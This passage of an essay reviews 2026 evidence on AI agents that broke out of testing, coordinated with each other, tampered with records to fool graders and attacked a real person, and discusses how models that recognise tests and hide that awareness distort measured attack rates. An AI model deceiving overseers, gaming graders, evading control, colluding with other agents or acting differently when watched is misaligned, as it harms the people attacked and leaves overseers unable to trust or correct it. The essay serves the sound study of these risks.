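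If one side would have given such an incident a 60% chance and the other 40%, the incident shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.5. It is much stronger evidence against the view that it's easy to make AIs nice, as are the six cases in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix. It is also slight evidence against the idea that a dangerous AI will behave well until it can seize power. Wijk and colleagues found that when OpenAI's agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, the aim they gave was always to fool the automatic grader, never people.

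The scale surprised even people who took the danger seriously. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few agents to have broken out separately, and hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others. In her view, the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thought it might be the last clear warning, because agents that tried to deceive human investigators could hide much better.

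Cotra expected that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, the best agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company without permission. Researchers could test whether agents have the necessary skills, but outsiders would see no sign of a successful secret operation.

Other people drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines had gone up "a lot". *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares such tests to crash tests of cars without seat belts or airbags. AISI did switch off the filters that normally block misuse and give the agents open internet access, so its results don't show how often the public versions misbehave. But the comparison leaves out that the tests also showed what the AIs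 chose to do. Switching off a filter makes it easier for an AI to deceive a stranger, but it doesn't explain why the AI would choose to.

The two sides differ more about what should happen next, and the evidence on repairs is mixed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both faults in its reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove them. AISI had also seen a model try to get into its testing systems from an outside service during an impossible task. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

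After the incidents, OpenAI announced new measures for its infrastructure, testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. This is the process Barnett and colleagues described. But most of these changes only make it harder for an AI to do damage. They don't change what it tries to do, and a stronger AI might get round them.

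### Tests that an AI can recognise

A bomb tested in the desert explodes as it would over a city, but an AI may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. This makes it harder to tell whether attempts to correct its motives have worked.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the AI's target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they had said it would do real harm, although for some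 of them this depended on how the researchers worded the question. Asking an AI whether an action would be wrong is evidently a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment, so the result may only partly reflect the improvement that Barnett and colleagues would expect. Järviniemi and colleagues left another new model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

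An AI's ability to recognize tests could greatly distort the attack rate researchers measure. Suppose an AI attacks in 40% of the situations it takes to be real and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects 10% of tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of 36%. If the next version suspects 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2%, even though that version is just as dangerous outside the laboratory.

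Researchers could correct for this by counting only the runs in which the AI did not suspect a test, but those runs are hard to identify because AIs often don't disclose their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) and disclosed its awareness more often (11%). A better method is to alter the AI's level of suspicion and measure how its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

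An AI that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may do things to victims it thinks are imaginary that it wouldn't do to real people. Mythos 5 often said that its target was simulated, but for poor reasons. One was that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when an AI says it is in a simulation, because the people in the original incident were real.

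Good results from newer models are therefore becoming harder to trust, though bad results remain informative. This is a problem for Barnett and colleagues, whose view predicts good behaviour by stronger AIs. The problem may get worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that help people oversee AIs were weakening.

Records of ordinary use also provide evidence, from situations nobody has staged. In August AISI knew of no clear sign of similar attacks outside tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents AISI tested had fewer safeguards than the public versions and a task that sometimes seemed impossible within the rules. Studying ordinary use also doesn't entirely remove the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested, because some say they are in a simulation even when they are working for real users.
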